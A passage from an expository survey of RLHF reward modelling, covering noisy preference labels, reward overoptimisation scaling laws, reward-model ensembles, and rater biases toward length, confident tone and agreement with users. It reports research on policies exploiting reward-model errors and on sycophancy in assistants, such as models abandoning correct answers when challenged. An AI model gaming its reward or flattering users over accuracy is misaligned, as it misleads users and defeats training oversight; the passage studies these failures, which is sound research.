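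The correction also gets harder as ε approaches one half. At ε = 0.4 the weights on the two losses are 3 and −2, and at 0.49 they are 25.5 and −24.5, so the result is a small difference between two large quantities. At exactly one half the formula divides by zero, and the labels contain no information. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove the same dependence on ε for a simplified class of policies, where the trained policy's shortfall in reward is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) times the square root of the ratio of parameters to pairs.

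Their proof assumes that ε is known, but in practice they tune it on held-out data. If ε is set too high, the corrected preference can exceed 100%, and the fitted gap then grows without limit. For example, correcting a 74:26 split for 30% flips gives a preference of 110%. They tested the loss by flipping labels in film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF data, then training policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. High flip rates significantly reduced the performance of ordinary DPO, and the unbiased loss performed better than label smoothing on the flipped data.

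### Relabelling by vote

The corrections above use one flip rate for the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues tried to find which individual labels were wrong. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the ten score gaps (chosen minus rejected) for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on those labels.

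Some of these labels look like mistakes. In one pair, the question was how to study efficiently for a test. The rater chose "That's a tough one" over a response with several sensible strategies, which the models scored 5.86 points higher. The team also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge the validation pairs. Its choices matched 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs where the models' scores most strongly favored the rater's choice, 54.4% where their average gap was near zero, and 16.4% where the scores most strongly favored the other response.

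Reward models trained only on the lowest-ranked fifth of the training pairs did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those pairs' labels improved accuracy. Reward models trained on the data with the lowest-ranked 10% of labels reversed were then used to train policies. GPT-4 compared policies from two versions of this method with a policy trained in the ordinary way. On harmlessness, the two versions won 59% and 66% of the time and lost no more than 10%. On helpfulness, they won 20–28% and lost 16–20%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

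The results call for caution because they show no clear gain in helpfulness and because GPT-4 both checked the votes and judged the policies. The voting models also learned from the same raters, so when most raters share a mistake, the models are more likely to overrule the few who avoided it than to correct it.

### Graded labels

Raters often know which of their choices were close, and recent datasets record this with grades such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways developers had used these grades. Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a margin from the score gap, up to 3 for the strongest grade, so a strong preference needed a wider gap to reach the same loss. HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, which gives strong preferences more influence on training but does not change the best gap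 for a pair considered alone. A third approach turned the grades into probabilities, such as 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest, which correspond to gaps of 2.94 and 0.62. The developers had to choose the numbers by hand in all three approaches.

The paper replaces these choices with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the range of possible score gaps at thresholds, which are fitted together with the reward model. If the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a pair's true gap is 1, the model predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 35%, "about equal" 20%, "slightly worse" 14% and "much worse" 5%. A "slightly worse" label on this pair is therefore unsurprising and changes the scores less than "much worse" would, whereas with binary labels both would count as "worse" and have the same effect.

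On held-out data, the fitted models came within one grade of the rater's answer about 85% of the time, and they matched or beat the older methods on benchmarks. Like the Bradley-Terry scores, the thresholds can grow without limit if the model orders every training example correctly, so the method needs a penalty on large values. It also uses the same thresholds for every rater, so a rater who says "significantly better" about everything will still have too much influence.

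### Estimated noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, to estimate the share of wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
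| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flag in the last column means that a model could not predict the label, which can happen because the label is wrong, the pair is a toss-up, or the model lacks some information. The column is therefore not an error rate. Labels with a consistent bias are easy to predict, so few of them are flagged. The low figure for UltraFeedback shows that its AI grader was consistent, but the grader could still be consistently wrong.

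The high figures may also come partly from the method, which labels single responses, although HH-RLHF consists of comparisons. Pan and colleagues do not explain how they converted the comparisons, but they count 321,600 samples, about twice the 160,000 pairs that Lin and colleagues give for the training data, so each response probably received its own label of chosen or rejected. But whether a rater chose a response depends on the alternative. Suppose raters never make mistakes and the two responses in each pair vary randomly in quality. A model that measures one response's quality exactly, without seeing the other response, will still predict the wrong label a quarter of the time, because good responses sometimes lose to better ones. A program that flags only confident disagreements would report an error rate below a quarter, but still well above zero.

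Raters' agreement with researchers implies that 24% or 37% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, depending on how reliable the researchers were. The vote of ten reward models went against about 25% of the labels, and Cleanlab flagged 39%. The similarity of these estimates is limited evidence that they are accurate, because every method counts some pairs with no clearly better response as errors. The reward models had also been trained on the labels they were used to check, which would tend to hide some mistakes.

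### When the error rate depends on the prompt

Even an accurate average error rate would not be enough to correct the loss, because errors can be more common on some pairs than on others. In a test by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4 judged 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. It gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the pairs with the largest differences in reward-model score, but on fewer than 40% of those with the smallest. Its agreement with the original labels was also lower on the pairs with the smallest differences. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts more disagreement on close pairs. But hard prompts can also cause errors where the true difference is large, as when a rater can't check a technical claim.

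Suppose raters flip 2% of labels when the responses differ in tidiness and 38% when they differ in technical accuracy, for an average of 20%. Careful raters would prefer the better response 90% of the time in both cases, so the true reward gap is 2.20 for each. The labels split 88:12 for tidiness and 60:40 for accuracy, and the standard loss fits gaps of 2.03 and 0.39. Correcting both for the average flip rate of 20% makes this imbalance worse. The accuracy gap rises to only 0.66, while the tidiness gap grows without limit because the corrected preference exceeds 100%.

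This also breaks the rule that random flips preserve the order of responses. If accuracy and tidiness simply add up, an accurate but untidy answer and a tidy but inaccurate one have equal true scores, but the standard fit puts the tidy answer ahead by 1.64. At β = 1 the optimal policy would write the tidy answer about five times as often as the accurate one, and at β = 0.1 it would almost always write the tidy one. This happens because raters make more errors about accuracy than about tidiness, even though no rater in this example prefers tidiness to accuracy.

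Wang and colleagues tried traditional methods for noisy labels and thought them poorly suited to preferences, because most assume that errors are unrelated to the example. Pan and colleagues agree, and propose a method that compares each label with the model's scores for responses of similar meaning. It removes the labels that fit those scores worst, up to the share that Cleanlab flagged, so it would discard nearly half of SHP whether or not those labels are wrong.

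They tested it on the three datasets with low flag rates, converting the ratings into two classes and flipping 20% of the training labels. On HelpSteer, the standard loss explained 9% of the variation in the unaltered test labels, compared with 12% for a correction based on estimated flip rates and 31% for the new method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 64%, 67% and 77%. Raising the flip rate from 5% to 20% lowered the new method's results only moderately, from 38% to 31% on HelpSteer and from 79% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

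The effect on finished policies was smaller. Training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with the new reward model instead of the standard one raised the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 72.7% to 74.5%. The comparison does not show how much the noise itself had reduced safety, because it includes no matching policies trained with and without the flips. The reward-model tests also do not show whether the method can handle errors that depend on the prompt, because the flips that Pan and colleagues injected depended at most on a label's class and were no more common on hard prompts than on easy ones.

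## Training too hard against a learned reward

A reward model can order held-out preference pairs well and still be a poor guide once training pushes the policy toward its highest scores. Stiennon and colleagues found this in their summarisation project when they trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL penalties. Raters compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but raters liked the summaries less and less, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

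The problem also affects measures that aren't learned. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the wording a summary shares with a human-written one. When the team used best-of-N sampling to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### A large reward model in place of raters

Every point on such a curve needs new human comparisons, so mapping it in detail is expensive. To avoid this cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models,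 with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's scores for the policy's responses.

The true reward rose and then fell under both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in true reward, R, followed these two formulas:

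best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward climbs at first, and β measures how strongly the curve bends back down. Both constants come from fitting the curves, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. This β is separate from the weight of the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most of their runs.

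The formulas are empirical, so their value depends on how well they predict new results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then sampled up to N = 60,000 and found that it still fitted well. The formula for reinforcement learning must fail close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. The team tried versions without this defect, but those extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

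### Where the true reward peaks

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and reward measured in standard deviations of the stand-in's scores, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. By the usual formula for best-of-N, that corresponds to about 147 samples.

| N | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
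|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, choosing from 60,000 responses gives about the same gain as choosing from four. The gain declines slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. It would reach zero only when N was about 24 million.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain there is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4. It returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak divergence. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so it is sensitive to small changes in α or β. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to a divergence of 20 and raises the gain there to 1.79.

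### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the scores doesn't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that a response's expected advantage in true reward is then a fixed share of its advantage in learned reward:

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, then on average 80% of a response's score above the mean is true reward. A response that scores 5 points above average is on average 4 points better, and one that scores 10 above is 8 points better. Optimisation partly selects for errors that raise the score, but more optimisation still increases the true reward. Noise with a different distribution can give worse results.

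Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep raising its score for every extra sentence, even at lengths where more sentences add nothing. They interpret the fitted β as a measure of this failure and α as reflecting the loss to noise, but the experiments don't test this interpretation separately.

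### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for all sizes, while β fell as the reward models grew. By the calculation above, a lower β moves the peak outward and upward.

More data also helped, but only past about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the held-out loss only to 0.686, from 0.693 for pure guessing. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. The constants followed a less clean trend with data than with model size.

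Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation, though the team compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and true reward was nearly the same. The team had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model faster.

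Surprisingly, given how widely developers rely on it, the KL penalty raised the learned reward at any given divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward. Runs with the penalty followed the same curve of true reward against divergence and settled at an earlier point on it, much as if training had been stopped early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

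They also found that the KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same point, both as the true reward rose and as it fell. The two methods looked much more alike when the true reward was plotted against the learned reward instead, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher true reward.

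One way to delay the peak is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model along the way. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and the constants stay the same in every round, adding up the rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. The second figure is probably too high, because each round starts again at the steep beginning of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Taken literally, the formula implies that gains grow without limit as the rounds get shorter, but Gao and colleagues expect it to break down below some minimum distance.

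### What the stand-in leaves out

One of the paper's sample questions, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how far the stand-in's scores can be from a person's judgement. With N = 10, the small reward model selected "A sponge", which the stand-in scored at 0.48. With N between 100 and 1,000, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a learned reward of 0.90 but a stand-in score of −0.34. This is ordinary overoptimisation. But with N = 30,000 it selected an answer about a pothole, and the stand-in gave that 0.55, a higher score than it gave the correct answer, the sponge.

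The experiment uses a second reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, so it counts behaviour that exploits the stand-in's errors as an improvement. Those errors include any bias the stand-in picked up from the people who labelled its training data. If those people favoured long answers, the stand-in probably does too, and a policy that learns to ramble receives a higher "true" reward. The curves measure the distance between two reward models. Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work that labels can differ from what people actually want, and that their setting captures none of the resulting overoptimisation.

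Reward models with similar training may also share mistakes, which would hide some of the overoptimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this by evaluating the same policies with two models. One was a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, and the other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more overoptimisation.

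The fall also appeared with human raters in the summarisation project, so it is not an artefact of the design. The position of the peak is much less certain, and a developer who estimated it using a stand-in for human raters would probably stop training too late.

### The value of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up that question. In their model the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no method can raise the expected true reward by more than

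σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

One half of the bound comes from the limit on divergence. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and picking it produces a divergence of roughly log N, so a limit of K allows a gain of about σ√(2K). The other half comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the gain can't exceed what the best of the relevant responses would give.

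Whichever limit is lower decides the outcome, so the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, ten times as many comparisons justify roughly ten times as many samples. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ, or by 37%. The same increase cuts the random error of fitted scores to a tenth of its earlier value, so extra data improves the accuracy of the scores much faster than it improves the policy.

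Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached. For the smallest reward model and clean labels, they compared four ways in which this peak might grow with M:

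| Peak gain grows with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They can't distinguish between the top two rows for this reward model, although tests on the two larger reward models favoured √(log M) when the labels were clean. The pattern also held when the team reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the exact solution under a KL penalty. It still held, with a slightly looser fit, when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

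On the fitted curve, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 10,000 gives about half of the improvement gained by increasing it from 600 to 300,000. The fit is close enough that there is little sign of the threshold Gao and colleagues saw near 2,000 comparisons, perhaps because the newer reward models start from much stronger language models.

Some of the gain may come from more varied prompts or longer training rather than from the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues took 300 comparisons from every prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. The reward model received one training update on the smallest dataset, which covers two prompts, and 500 updates on the largest, which covers 1,000. They also used no human raters and trained no policies, and they found each peak by consulting the stand-in, which a developer with only a learned reward can't do.

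The theory explains where the gains end better than why they reverse. Its proof that the bound is nearly attainable uses an ideal reward model, whose scores equal the average true reward given the labels. With such a model, the expected true reward levels off as the divergence budget grows, but a larger budget never lowers it. The decline seen in practice must come from errors that an ideal reward model wouldn't make.

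### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward network mistakenly gives a high score, a second may not make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues had already averaged several reward networks in 2017. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score in the ensemble. The other subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average, so disagreement lowers the reward.

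Suppose five reward models score three responses, and the variance has a weight of 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one model overrates it | 3.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| B: all models rate it correctly | 1.3 from each | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| C: all models overrate it | 3.0 from each | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

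Averaging ranks A above B because of one bad score. Both cautious rules correct this, but none of the three rules can fix the problem with C.

Coste and colleagues repeated the stand-in design with open models and randomly reversed 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among raters. The five reward models in each ensemble were trained on the same labels but differed in the random starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the data. With best-of-N up to 12,500 samples, all three rules for combining their scores beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

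Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the true reward considerably lower. The disagreement between members suggests why the variance rule worked. With noisy labels, disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the average score, but rose by only about 20% when the variance rule penalised it. The policy trained on the average had evidently moved toward responses that some members overrated.

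### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. The team then fine-tuned each version five times on the preference data, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from different ones.

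The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models scored the same 64 summaries, they had the same top-scoring summary 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they didn't. The preference data left much of the models' scoring undetermined, and much of that depended on pretraining.

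The models' scores are difficult to combine because each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. The lowest of five scores may be lowest only because it comes from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each preference pair toward a sum of zero, which puts all the models on a common scale.

With best-of-64 on summaries, the average single reward model beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model acting as judge. Averaging five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining to 90.0%. The difference was much larger under strong reinforcement learning. The next table gives the judge's average score for answers in the helpfulness task, where the policy trained against the smallest reward models:

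| KL weight β | Single model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Both ensembles in this table average their members' scores. At a weight of 0.1, using an ensemble makes little difference. At 0.025, the single model and the ensemble with shared pretraining have lost nearly all their gains, and the ensemble with separate pretraining has also passed its peak.

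The cautious rules did less well here than in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives, and plain averaging was the best or close to it. On summaries, the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models. They may help mainly when the individual models are weak and noisy, as Coste and colleagues' were.

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the trained policies wrote. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers contained a list. After training against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half of the policy's answers contained one. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave high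 scores to outputs with these features, so the ensemble did too.

Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training magnified that preference far beyond anything in the data. Rater preference is a weaker explanation for the lists, because raters chose answers with and without lists equally often. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same direction once the policy has moved away from the training data. Ensembles give useful warnings when familiar responses are hard to rank, but they tend to be too confident about unfamiliar responses, which strong optimisation leads the policy to produce.

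Pretraining each reward model separately also takes a lot of computation, and even ensembles that share pretraining need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore seeks a measure of uncertainty that needs only one reward model. Ensembles with shared pretraining are still used for comparison. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) compares its method with the average of five small reward models that share their pretraining, but not with the stronger, separately pretrained kind of ensemble. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO, where overoptimisation occurs without a separate reward model.

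*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that using different seeds, or even different models, in an ensemble doesn't guarantee that its reward models will make different errors on the responses that optimisation reaches. Their agreement on ordinary responses doesn't show whether those errors will differ either. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models looked almost interchangeable until they scored the output of a policy trained against one of them.

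## What raters reward besides quality: length, confidence and agreement

The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues combined into ensembles all gave high scores to long summaries and to answers containing lists, and some preferences like these come from the raters. Checking a claim takes effort, and raters often lack the knowledge or tools to do it. They can easily see how long an answer is, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user, and these features influence their choices along with quality. Researchers have documented such biases since 2019. Most are small in the labels but can grow large in the trained policy.

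### Copied summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how a team at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each task. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Raters preferred the summaries from a program that always copied the first three sentences over the model's on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

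This is partly because the team instructed raters to mark down inaccuracy and repetition but said nothing about copying, and copied sentences usually stay true. The team checked 30 summaries per model from each of two datasets. The copying model had 26 and 29 accurate summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written examples, which often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The team suspected that raters mainly looked for copying because it is very easy to check, which let them work quickly.

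The 96% figure came from the same workforce that had supplied the training labels, following the same instructions. If these raters overrated a feature in training, they would also overrate it in the test, and the team warned that this kind of evaluation was dangerous.

### Length

Several groups had noticed that responses get longer during RLHF, and had mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference pairs: WebGPT, in which raters compared long answers to questions; Stack, which infers preferences from upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, in which a program prompts a model to write one good and one bad response, without human raters.

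They sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes) and compared the learned reward before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band must come from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
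| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer responses. Only about 2% of the gain remained when responses of similar length were compared. That figure is rough, because few responses from before and after training were similar in length, but only 15% remained in a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more. The Stack responses started out close to the length limit, which may be why other features mattered more there.

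Of the three datasets, WebGPT has labels that favour longer responses least, yet the scores of the reward model trained on it track length most closely. Part of the bias therefore arises during training, because length is an easy pattern to learn in data that are otherwise hard to learn from. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little from those pairs. Where the model was confident, it tended to favour the longer response, and in nearly all of its confident mistakes the rater had chosen the shorter one.

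Even the labels' slight preference for longer answers would be enough to affect the trained model. A reward model that learned only this 55.7:44.3 split would score the longer answer 0.23 higher. With the KL weight β at 0.04, as in these experiments, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300.

Length is partly a legitimate goal, since a longer answer can be more informative. One experiment tested the effect of length alone by replacing the reward model with a reward for approaching a target number of tokens. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The corresponding figures for ordinary training with a learned reward were 58%, 58% and 63%.

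A preference among the judges for long answers can't fully explain this result. The team had the starting model write eight responses and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the responses of the policy trained for length, yet they won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length under a KL penalty apparently taught the model to write more descriptively. But if a reward that ignores content can match a learned reward, a rising win rate is poor evidence that the reward model has learned what raters value.

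### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether overall quality scores reflect the errors people would want them to. One group of raters marked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating text or making false statements. A different group scored the same responses overall from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less.

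The error marks themselves were unreliable. As an attention check, the team showed raters some responses that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge facts independently of the request. Their overall impression of a response seems to have affected how they judged its details.

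For the main experiment, the team used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with authority, and collected ratings of 1,500 responses. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Raters missed factual errors, and missed more when the response sounded confident. This bias even led raters to find more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, when the team's own check found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

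The effect of a confident tone is rater bias rather than label noise, because it moves the labels in one direction. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias, and agreement between raters would not reveal it.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this could be because good answers deserve a confident tone. There is only weak evidence that training amplifies raters' preference for assertive answers. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but only a handful of models were compared, and they differed in many other ways.

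### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found it in all of them. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

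"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether preference data encourages sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did about as well, so the features captured most of what could be predicted.

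No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although its exact rank depended on how the team set up the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the chance, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

A separate test covered that case with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a similar reward model, while the corrections were short and gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers still scored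 higher 45% of the time. Human raters also generally chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they had not stated the false beliefs themselves. The team had barred them from looking anything up.

More optimisation sometimes reduced sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 samples selected answers that conformed less to users' mistaken beliefs and repeated fewer of their errors. During reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated errors both increased. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

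Later work suggests that preference data plays a smaller role than it seemed to, and that its role depends more on who supplies it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreeing with a user who is right is good service. They used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check of 299 examples, the model's grades matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

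| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of the agreement they preferred was appropriate, such as agreement with valid factual claims. The datasets differed when users were wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, who examined four datasets and found significantly more of what they call social sycophancy in preferred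 responses than in rejected ones, though the margins were small.

The gap could come from differences in how the three projects collected preferences, or from their mix of prompts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like, HH-RLHF asked paid workers to choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

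If most users in a dataset are right, raters who reward accuracy will also reward agreement with the user. The reward model may learn to reward agreement instead of accuracy because agreement is easier to recognise. This is harmless when the user is right, but the model would also reward responses that agree with users who are wrong.

### How a small tilt grows

A 59:41 preference looks too weak to change a model's character. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for a response that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight, w = exp(r/β), and divides it by Z, the average weight. The new rate of agreement is therefore E[A·w]/Z, with the average taken over responses from the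 reference policy. Subtracting the old rate, E[A], leaves

change in agreement = (E[A·w] − E[A]·E[w]) / Z = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

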